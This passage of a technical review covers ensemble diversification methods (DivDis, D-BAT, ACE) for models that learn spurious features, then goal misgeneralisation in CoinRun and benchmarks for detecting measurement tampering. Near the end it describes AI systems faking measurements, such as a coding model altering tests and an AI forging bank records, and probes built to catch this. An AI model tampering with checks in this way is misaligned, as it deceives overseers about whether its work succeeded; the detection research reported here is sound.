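| Reversed colour | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Shape | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always "3" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The reversed head disagrees with the colour head as much as possible, but its answers can be worked out exactly from the colour head's. The shape head disagrees with the colour head on only half of the images, but its answers are statistically independent of the colour head's.

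Mutual information measures this dependence. For heads $i$ and $j$, let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, averaged over the unlabelled images, and let $P_i(a)$ and $P_j(b)$ be how often each head gives those answers. Then

$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}.$$

The mutual information between the heads' predictions is zero when the heads are independent. For two heads that each answer "3" half of the time, its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches both when they always agree and when they always disagree.

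The last row of the table shows a loophole. A head that always answers "3" on unlabelled images is independent of every other head but useless. DivDis closes it with a term that compares each head's overall proportions of answers with an expected distribution $p(y)$, usually the proportions in the training labels. The full objective is

$$\sum_i \text{loss of }f_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_i\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

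If half of the training digits are 3s, a head that always answers "3" has a KL penalty of 0.69, while the shape head has none. In a simple two-feature test, both heads learned nearly the same rule at first, then diverged after about 100 steps, once they fitted the labels well.

Independence doesn't guarantee that a head has learned anything useful either. A head could fit the labelled images but classify the unlabelled ones by stroke thickness. If thickness is unrelated to colour and half of the strokes are thick, this minimises all three terms. A head that gives every unlabelled image a probability of 0.5 also minimises both diversity terms. D-BAT does penalise such uncertain predictions, because its loss is lower when $h_2$ confidently contradicts a confident $h_1$.

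### Which target is right

Whether opposite or independent answers are the better target depends on the unlabelled images. If they include only green 3s and red 8s, a colour head and a shape head give opposite answers on every image. Their mutual information is then 0.69, the maximum, so DivDis penalises the pair it should find. Pagliardini and colleagues make this objection. They add that mutual information is defined over a set of images, so estimating it takes large batches, whereas the agreement loss applies to each image separately.

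D-BAT has the reverse problem when all four combinations are equally common. Half of the unlabelled images are then red 3s and green 8s, just like the training images, and the label and the agreement loss pull $h_2$ in opposite directions. If $h_1$ is certain of its answers and $h_2$ can choose its probabilities freely for each combination, the objective is lowest when $h_2$ gives a red 3 the correct label with probability

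$$\frac{2}{2+\alpha}.$$

At α = 1 this is 0.67, so $h_2$ is still right but much less confident. Above α = 2 it drops below one half, and $h_2$ becomes the exact inverse of the colour network, so it is wrong even on the training images.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove a similar contrast for linear classifiers with two features. They assume that the first classifier has learned the spurious feature and that both methods train the second classifier after it. When the two features always conflict in the unlabelled data, D-BAT finds the correct rule, while the DivDis loss gives both features equal weight. When the features are unrelated, the DivDis loss finds the correct rule, while D-BAT finds the inverse of the first classifier. The results of both methods therefore depend on how the features are related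 in the unlabelled data, which users often can't check without labels.

More recent work has used independence for other purposes. For example, *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) minimises mutual information between heads so that their disagreement identifies unlabelled images that belong to none of the known classes.

### Choosing a head from a few labels

To choose among the heads DivDis has trained, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ and ask a person to label the images where they differ most (16 in most of their experiments). They then keep the head that predicts the most of these labels correctly.

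Choosing between the heads takes few labels because images on which they all agree can't help. If one head uses colour and the other uses shape, a single labelled green 3 is enough to choose between them. With two heads and two possible answers, the whole difference in accuracy comes from the images on which they disagree. The images with the most disagreement may not be typical of the rest, though, because both heads are most confident on them.

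Labelling random images also works but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that, with $N$ heads, the best one wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

$$m=\frac{2\,(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads and 95% confidence, that is about 35 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and nearly 880 if it is 10. The number grows only slowly with more heads, but quickly as the heads become more similar in accuracy. These are worst-case figures. On the cars and trucks paired with digits, one label on a disputed image was enough to choose the better head, and 32 random labels also worked.

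A person can sometimes choose between heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a training image that influenced each head, and found that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head from a single picture. This is harder when the competing features overlap, as colour and shape do in a digit.

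### What DivDis achieved

Their main test used a version of Waterbirds whose training set has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label perfectly. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the model handles worst, so a model that relies on the background scores badly even if its average accuracy is high.

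| Method, with two heads or networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ensemble trained for perpendicular gradients | 33.4% |
| Plain ensemble, choosing one member from a few labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row shows that the extra labels explain little of the gain. Choosing between two independently trained networks hardly helps if both have learned the background. The label-proportion term had a smaller effect, since DivDis reached 77.5% without it. DivDis with four labels also did better than two methods that retrained a network on up to 128 labelled images from the new distribution.

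In 2021, Damien Teney and colleagues proposed the gradient method in the second row. It did better than DivDis on small collages (16 × 16 pixels) of four pictures, each from a different dataset and each equally predictive of the label in training. Sixteen separate networks trained this way reached 58.4% accuracy on the hardest of the four pictures, compared with 53.4% for four DivDis heads and 50% for guessing. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, the gradient method found only the easiest feature, while DivDis did about as well as before. This fits the earlier finding that networks can have perpendicular gradients and still rely on the same feature, which is easier when there are more pixels.

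DivDis gained less on datasets with real shortcuts. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube in place to treat it, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. For patients without a tube, DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737. On Camelyon17, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. D-BAT is the closest comparison because it also used unlabelled images from the validation hospital. It reached 88.8%, and the difference from DivDis is within the variation between runs.

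Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, were mixed. Lee and colleagues used it to create four tasks in which one facial attribute perfectly predicted another in the training data.

| Attribute to predict | Spurious attribute | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
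| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |

DivDis was much better on three tasks and worse on wavy hair, where ordinary training already did fairly well. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because ordinary training had neither the unlabelled images nor the 16 extra labels.

On the standard CelebA task, where the spurious attribute predicts the label in most but not all training images, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, reached 81.1% when tuned on validation data with group labels. With tuning on average accuracy alone, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Lee and colleagues present this as robustness to tuning, but 55.0% is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

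A likely reason is that the training labels in the standard task already contain counterexamples to the shortcut. Just Train Twice can learn from these directly, whereas DivDis depends on the labels being consistent with several rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard Waterbirds training set also has counterexamples, yet DivDis scored 85.6% on it, close to the 86.7% for Just Train Twice, when both had group labels for tuning.

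## What decides whether the disagreeing models are useful

When two networks fit the labels but disagree on unlabelled images, one may have learned colour and the other shape, or one may have learned nothing useful. Benoit and colleagues investigated what determines the outcome by varying the unlabelled images, the type of network and the number of models.

### How often the features conflict

In the coloured digits, let $r$ be the share of unlabelled images on which colour and shape conflict (the green 3s and red 8s). Suppose that half of the images are red and half are 3s. A colour network and a shape network then disagree on a share $r$ of the images, and the mutual information between their answers is

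$$I=\ln 2-H(r),\qquad H(r)=-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

$H(r)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. At $r=1/2$ the entropy is $\ln 2$, so the mutual information is zero. At $r=0$ and $r=1$ the entropy is zero, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$. An independence loss like DivDis's therefore penalises the right pair of networks unless $r$ is near 1/2.

When $r$ is above 1/2, the independence loss favours a second head that is only partly right. To be independent of colour, the head has to disagree with the colour head on half of all images. If it also classifies every red 3 and green 8 correctly, it disagrees only on conflicting images, and on a fraction $1/(2r)$ of them. Disagreeing with colour on those images means being right, so the head's accuracy on them is also $1/(2r)$.

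For D-BAT, which asks for opposite answers, the earlier calculation at $r=1/2$ extends to any $r$. Under the same assumptions, the loss is lowest when the second network gives a red 3 the correct label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-r)}.$$

This probability is 1 at $r=1$ and falls below one half once $\alpha(1-r)$ exceeds 1. Benoit and colleagues used a weight of $\alpha = 5$ for D-BAT in their main image experiments. At that weight, the probability is below one half when $r$ is below 0.8.

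| $r$ | Mutual information of colour and shape | Accuracy of an independent head on conflicting images | D-BAT's probability of the right answer on a red 3, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 67% | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 56% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 50% | 1 |

When $r$ is below 1/2, a head that fits the labels cannot disagree with colour often enough to be independent of it. At $r=0$, the unlabelled images don't help, because colour and shape agree on every one.

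The experiments followed this pattern. When Benoit and colleagues trained small networks on points with two numerical features, D-BAT found the right rule at $r=1$ but misclassified training points at $r=0.75$ and $r=0.5$. On the pictures of vehicles and clothes paired with digits, D-BAT again did best at $r=1$ and DivDis at $r=1/2$. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as $r$ moved away from a method's best value, and both methods fell to chance as $r$ approached 0. Tuning the weight on disagreement separately for each value of $r$ didn't change the pattern.

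The effect was much smaller on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the networks had to predict hair colour and gender was the spurious feature. To compare DivDis fairly with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues trained the two DivDis models one after the other.

| Unlabelled photographs on which gender and hair colour conflict | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.6% | 84.8% |
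| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| None | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method has its best result where the theory predicts, but using the other method's ideal data lowers the result by less than two points. Results drop sharply only when the features never conflict. For photographs like these, having some conflicting images seems to matter more than having exactly the right share of them.

Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of $r$, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable $r$. Estimating $r$ requires some labels. If the first network relies entirely on colour, $r$ is its error rate on the unlabelled images, so labelling a random sample of them would be enough to estimate it.

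### Why the choice of network matters

Real images allow many more rules than colour and shape, and most of the rules that disagree with one another are useless. Take four unlabelled images with two possible answers each, and write R where a rule is right and W where it is wrong. The seven rules RWRW, RRWW, RWWR, WWWW, WRWR, WWRR and WRRW are diverse, since any two give the same answer on at most two images, but none is right on more than two. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from coding theory to prove this more generally. For $N$ such images, where $N$ is a power of two, there are $2N-1$ rules that are each right on at most half of the images, and any two of them agree on at most half.

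A large network could represent any of these rules and still fit the training labels. Finding the right one therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, the kinds of rules its design and earlier training make it likely to learn.

To see what the second models had learned, Benoit and colleagues used a model's answers as labels, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on new images. If the answers follow a rule that such networks learn easily, the two should agree often. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, agreement was 0.63 for random answers and 0.83 for the true labels. It was 0.82 for D-BAT's answers and 0.81 for DivDis's, so both methods had found rules that are easy to learn. But those rules were often wrong, with an accuracy of 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, where guessing would give 50%.

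Pretraining the networks on ImageNet, a large general image collection, before training them on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. Agreement between runs was high in all four cases (0.86 or more), so it could not have shown which networks had learned to recognise birds.

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of design and pretraining. The designs were the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Supervised pretraining uses the ImageNet labels, while the pretraining methods MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO don't need labels. The table shows six of the combinations. It gives worst-group accuracy on the version of Waterbirds whose background perfectly predicts the training label, and average accuracy on the 65 classes of Office-Home. The D-BAT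 columns are for its second network, and the DivDis columns are for the better of its two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
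| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

Disagreement helped on Waterbirds, where D-BAT's second network beat the ordinary one in nine of the ten combinations. The effect depended on the network, with the supervised ResNet-50 gaining 40 points from DivDis while the supervised vision transformer lost 10. The best network was different for each dataset, and the second best was between 10 and 21 points behind it. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to the best network, since the vision transformer with MAE pretraining had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best in these tests.

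On Office-Home, accuracy depended far more on the network than on the training method. D-BAT changed accuracy by about six points at most. Six networks scored above 40% with ordinary training, and all six did worse with DivDis.

### One dataset, two values of r

The network and the unlabelled data also interact, because $r$ depends on which feature the first network learns. Benoit and colleagues showed this by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and finding two spurious rules that gave the true label on every training image. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without convolutions, tends to learn one rule, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other. In one unlabelled set, the MLP's rule was always wrong and the ResNet's was wrong half the time. In a second set, the roles were reversed.

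| Unlabelled data | D-BAT with the MLP | D-BAT with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rule always wrong, ResNet's wrong half of the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's rule always wrong, MLP's wrong half of the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked only when $r$ was 1 for the feature that its first network had learned. The training data stayed the same, so changing only the unlabelled images reversed which network was better. The setup was deliberately extreme. Replacing the MLP with a vision transformer gave the same reversal, but with smaller gaps of 18 and 11 points. Benoit and colleagues ran these tests only with D-BAT.

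### Why more models did not help

Training more models, in the hope that one would learn the right feature, helped little when Benoit and colleagues tried it with the second-best network for each method and dataset. D-BAT's second network reached 57.1% on Waterbirds, but the third, fourth and fifth reached only about 45%. The better of two DivDis heads scored 49.4%, and the best of five scored 48.4%. On Office-Home, going from two models to five raised D-BAT's best result by at most 0.7 points and lowered DivDis's by 2.8. Switching to the best network produced a much larger gain than any of these changes.

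For D-BAT on a question with two possible answers, a short calculation shows a likely reason. Suppose the first two networks are certain and give opposite answers to an image. A third network must agree with one of them. If it gives the first answer a probability $p$, its two agreement losses add up to

$$-\ln(1-p)-\ln p,$$

which is lowest at $p=1/2$. The loss therefore pushes the third network towards indecision on exactly the images where a new rule would be useful. This does not explain the result on Office-Home, where a third network could choose a third answer.

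DivDis avoids this problem because more than two heads can be independent of one another. But its accuracy on Waterbirds fell as Benoit and colleagues increased the number of heads to 64. They tentatively suggest that this is because averaging the loss over all pairs makes it hard to optimise with more than about eight heads.

### Recognising the dataset instead of learning a feature

D-BAT's second network can also learn to recognise the unlabelled images (by their thicker strokes, for example) and reverse the colour rule on them, a shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. This shortcut can have a lower loss than the correct rule, shape. The loss penalises agreement with the colour network on the unlabelled images, and a shape network agrees on a share $1-r$ of them, while a network that reverses the colour rule agrees on none. At $r=1$ the two have the same loss, so the outcome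 depends on which is easier to learn.

The shortcut can also go unnoticed in testing. When every unlabelled digit is a green 3 or a red 8, reversing the colour rule always gives the right answer, so a network that does this would score perfectly on similar images. It would be right only half of the time on thick digits in random colours. Test images on which the features are unrelated therefore give a better check.

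Larger networks find such shortcuts more easily. Pagliardini and colleagues give this as one reason why their ResNets needed smaller weights on disagreement than the small network LeNet did. The weight was smallest for Camelyon17, where there is an obvious shortcut because the labelled and unlabelled tissue images come from different hospitals.

The shortcut does not always appear, even when the two sets are easy to tell apart. In one test, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on the coloured digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9 in random colours as unlabelled images. D-BAT reached 90.1% test accuracy, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training. On the cars and trucks paired with digits, D-BAT's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other subjects instead of cars and trucks. The shortcut may explain part of this drop, but training on disagreement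 over images without vehicles also does less to make the second network learn what a car looks like.

### Doing without separate unlabelled images

Some newer methods alter training data to create the inputs on which models should disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* blurs training images. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds random noise to training inputs and requires the ensemble members to differ on those noisy inputs from a reference model trained once on the original data.

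Altered copies cannot separate colour from shape, because a blurred red 3 is still red and still a 3. The two features never conflict, so $r$ is 0. Both methods instead aim to detect unfamiliar inputs from the members' disagreement. Learning to recognise blur or noise does less harm there, though members that disagree only on blurred images may still agree on other kinds of unfamiliar input.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, use difficult training images instead of altered ones. Every member fits the labels, and D-BAT's agreement loss applies to the same images with a weight of

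$$w_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ensemble loss on image $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is its average over the current batch. If the average loss is 2 early in training, a typical image has a weight of 0.5. If the average later falls to 0.5, a typical image has a weight of 2, and one with a loss of 2.5 has a weight of 10. Disagreement therefore matters most late in training and on images that the ensemble gets wrong. This partly addresses the problem that Abe and colleagues found, where diversity terms mostly separated predictions that were already correct.

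Comparing every pair of members takes a lot of computation, so the method selects two members at random for each batch. Rubinstein and colleagues trained ensembles of five on ImageNet, starting from a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection and changing only its last two layers. They tested the ensembles on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-A (unusually difficult photographs) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects).

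| Members selected per batch | Seconds per pass through the data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 85.3% | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| 3 | 388 | 85.2% | 41.4% | 47.4% |
| 4 | 423 | 85.2% | 40.3% | 46.8% |
| 5 (all) | 585 | 85.1% | 37.6% | 44.9% |

With two members selected, the ensemble beat both a single network (37.9% on ImageNet-A and 44.7% on ImageNet-R) and an ensemble trained with D-BAT's loss on separate unlabelled images (37.8% and 45.2%). But the advantage disappeared when all five members took part in every batch, so most of the gain came from random selection rather than disagreement on difficult images. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that random selection sometimes produced diversity without any disagreement term. In those cases, it presumably determines which members learn from each batch, which would make it similar to bagging.

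Larger ensembles helped here, unlike in Benoit and colleagues' experiments. With 50 members, accuracy rose to 50.1% on ImageNet-A and 54.0% on ImageNet-R but fell to 83.7% on ordinary photographs. The gain also depended on the network. With only the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained, the method reached 20.8% on ImageNet-R, the same as independently trained members.

A test on Waterbirds gives better evidence for the disagreement term, because it used no random selection. An ensemble of four had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6% with this method, 78.3% with either D-BAT or DivDis, and 72.0% with ordinary training. The counterexamples in the standard Waterbirds training set are probably among the difficult images, but the coloured digits have no counterexamples, so no training image is especially difficult for a colour network. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same objection to Just Train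 Twice, which also relies on the first network's mistakes.

### Disagreement at its maximum

Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement to detect unfamiliar images. To score an image, they take the highest probability that any member gives to each class and add these up over all the classes. With five members that are each certain of their answer, the score ranges from 1 if they all agree to 5 if they all give different answers.

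This score gave the best detection results among the ensembles compared. Its AUROC was 0.681 for mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.643 for the best alternative, and 0.977 for photographs of species outside the ImageNet classes, compared with 0.971.

However, the ensemble that was best at detecting corruption classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every image, so counting the answers no longer distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Only the graded score still differed, averaging 3.98 on ordinary photographs and 4.16 on mildly corrupted ones. The ensemble that was best at detecting new kinds of object was still 82.9% accurate, about 2.5 points below a single network.

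### A test on language models

Diversity terms have also given weak results in language modelling. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared several of them with ensembles whose members differ only through randomness in training. One method makes networks differ in which inputs their internal features treat as similar. It substantially improved image classification, but none of its variants beat the random ensembles on text from outside the training distribution. Negative correlation learning made no significant difference there with any of three distance measures, and neither did giving extra weight to tokens that earlier members had predicted badly.

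## Rival readings of a goal, and asking a person to choose

An agent can learn the wrong goal, just as a classifier can learn colour instead of shape. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. If pursuing either of two goals would earn the same reward throughout training, the reward can't show which one the designers meant.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.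 They had learned to go right, and agents trained from different random initializations behaved the same way.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its designers didn't intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

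The goal an agent learns depends partly on simplicity bias. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape, as networks do with the coloured digits. More varied training helps. Agents pursued the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. But this remedy requires designers to know which features to separate, and to have rewards for levels that separate them.

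### Why an ordinary ensemble misses the second goal

A reward model is a model that learns to score outcomes, usually from people's judgements, and then supplies the reward for training another model. Suppose five reward models learn from CoinRun's training levels. At least two rules fit the data:

| Outcome | In the training levels? | Score under "go right" | Score under "get the coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
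| The agent reaches a coin at the right-hand end | yes | high | high |
| The agent reaches the end without the coin | no | high | low |
| The agent reaches a coin in the middle | no | low | high |

All five models agree on the training levels whichever rule they have learned. They would disagree about the last two outcomes only if they had learned different rules, but simplicity bias makes it likely that all five have learned "go right".

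In *\$100/\$50 rewards for good references*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) offered money for work on a method that could find both rules from the game data alone, without a list of candidate features. Oliver Daniels replied that the usual measures of diversity in predictions probably wouldn't help, because both rules predict the same reward in training. He suggested comparing the models' internal representations instead. But the experiments on dissimilar features showed that networks can differ internally and still give nearly the same answers.

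Reward models for language can share mistakes too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a case in which several reward models, all trained on human judgements of helpfulness, gave a high score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the request. A person who reviewed only the replies on which the models disagreed would not have seen that reply.

### How ACE chose a goal in CoinRun

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept or goal from the setting where it was defined to a wider one while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the definition of death. A stopped heart was once a good definition, because permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay always followed. Heart surgery made it possible to stop a heart without either of these following, so an AI system that still used the old definition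 would count transplant patients as dead.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to the game in four steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. This produced labelled examples of situations with and without reward, each made up of the last two images and a code for the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with coins in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward information there.
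3. ACE compared the two sets of data and produced two reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person could then compare two images, each with a high score under one of the functions, and pick the one that showed the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two functions without asking anyone. They measured how often each agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels.

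| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the simple rule, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The simple rule succeeds so often because the coin frequently lies in its path. The paper's "more than four-fold improvement" compares the gains in the last column. In absolute terms, ACE with a person's choice missed the coin in 28% of levels, about 13 percentage points fewer than ordinary training. Still, the ACE agent's behaviour suggests a different goal from the ordinary agent's. In one level both agents passed the coin, but the ACE agent turned back for it while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

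Some of the gain may come from practice, because the ACE agent trained on levels with random coins and the ordinary agent didn't. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary agent the same extra training with "go right" as its reward. It is also hard to tell what made ACE work, because Armstrong and colleagues give no loss function and don't compare it with DivDis or an ordinary ensemble of reward models. They describe it as a proprietary algorithm that uses unlabelled data and diversification.

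Armstrong and colleagues titled their paper *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, and they suggest in its conclusion that ACE "could scale to a full solution". Their evidence comes from one game, with two candidate goals that they knew in advance and that a person can tell apart at a glance. It shows that a second goal can be recovered in a case like this, which is much less than the title claims. They describe success in one environment as "a good start".

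### Selective disagreement

A later paper does give a loss function for ACE. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train two heads to fit the labelled data and to disagree on only some of the unlabelled data. The user supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on $r$, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two features conflict. For $N$ unlabelled inputs and two possible answers, the disagreement loss is

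$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[-\log p_1(0)-\log p_2(1)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1(1)-\log p_2(0)\big],\qquad k=\frac{\bar rN}{2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the heads' probabilities for input $x$. $T_{01}$ contains the $k$ inputs on which the first head is most likely to answer 0 while the second answers 1, and $T_{10}$ contains the $k$ inputs most likely to get the opposite answers.

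With 100 unlabelled coloured digits and $\bar r=0.2$, the loss acts on the ten inputs most likely to produce each of the two possible disagreements. Suppose the first head gives a green 3 a 0.6 probability of being an "8", and the second gives it a 0.6 probability of being a "3". This pair of answers has a probability of 0.36. If both heads give a red 3 a 0.95 probability of being a "3", each pair of opposite answers has a probability of only about 0.05. The loss therefore selects the green 3 and makes both heads more confident in their different answers, but does not act on the red 3. Training thus turns small chance differences between the heads into two distinct rules.

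Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules has zero disagreement loss as long as the lower bound is not too high. This requirement is weaker than those of D-BAT and DivDis, which each need a particular relationship between features. Benoit and colleagues showed that this relationship can determine whether those methods work. But pairs other than the correct one can also have zero loss. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads, as in D-BAT, can disagree based on unrelated features.

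The user still needs a rough idea of $r$. On six image and text datasets, a lower bound of 0.1 gave the best results of any method when $r$ was 0.1. A bound of 0.5 did best when $r$ was 0.5 or more, but poorly when $r$ was lower. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't clearly worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on more realistic images, although they used the true answers to set the cut-off.

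On the standard Waterbirds dataset, ACE with a bound of 0.5 had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, a difference within the variation between runs. The other head improved more clearly, identifying the background correctly 90.7% of the time with ACE and 72.9% with DivDis. A person who has to choose between heads can more easily judge one that follows a single recognisable feature than one that mixes two.

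### Telling a good outcome from a faked measurement

People can see whether an agent has reached a coin, but in other tasks they must rely on measurements of the outcome. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study what happens if an AI system manipulates several measurements to make a failure look like a success. For example, a coding model might alter a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

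One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and three checks then report the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one example the diamond is gone, but an equally hard rock remains and the protector has overwritten the other two checks, so all three indicate a diamond.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, for which the checks always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives (the diamond is there and all the checks are positive) and 10% are fake positives (all the checks are positive but the diamond is gone). The untrusted programs stand for cases that people don't understand, unlike the trusted ones, so their true answers are unavailable during training. A classifier that fits the trusted labels could have learned "the diamond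 is there" or "all the checks are positive", which is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun. The score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones.

One detection method Roger and colleagues tested uses disagreement between measurements instead of between models. If two checks detect a diamond and the third doesn't, someone has probably tried to tamper and failed. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier on a language model's internal features, to recognise these contradictory cases, then uses it to flag successful tampering.

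Daniels and colleagues compared this probe with ACE and DivDis on the diamond programs and on a set of stories in which an AI system has to earn a profit but sometimes plans to fake the bank records instead. ACE and DivDis treated all the untrusted cases as unlabelled and ignored their measurements. The probe still did best, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for it, so small differences in training may matter. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds and did much better than the simpler baselines on the stories. DivDis beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE.

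ACE could be more useful than the probe against a system whose tampering always succeeds, because the probe would have no contradictory measurements to learn from. But the test was fairly easy for ACE. Its lower bound of 0.1 was close to the true share of fake positives, which a real overseer wouldn't know. Daniels and colleagues also left out the two datasets where Roger and colleagues had found detection hardest. No agent in either paper learned to evade the detector.

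Nobody had to choose between the heads in this test, because Daniels and colleagues assumed that tampering works in only one direction. They trained the heads to disagree only by having one answer "no diamond" where the other answered "all checks positive", so they knew in advance which head was meant to follow the truth. This approach requires knowing how the tampering works. The assumption may not hold exactly even in this test, since in some of the stories someone else tries to make a success look like a failure.

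### The argument for asking only about disagreements

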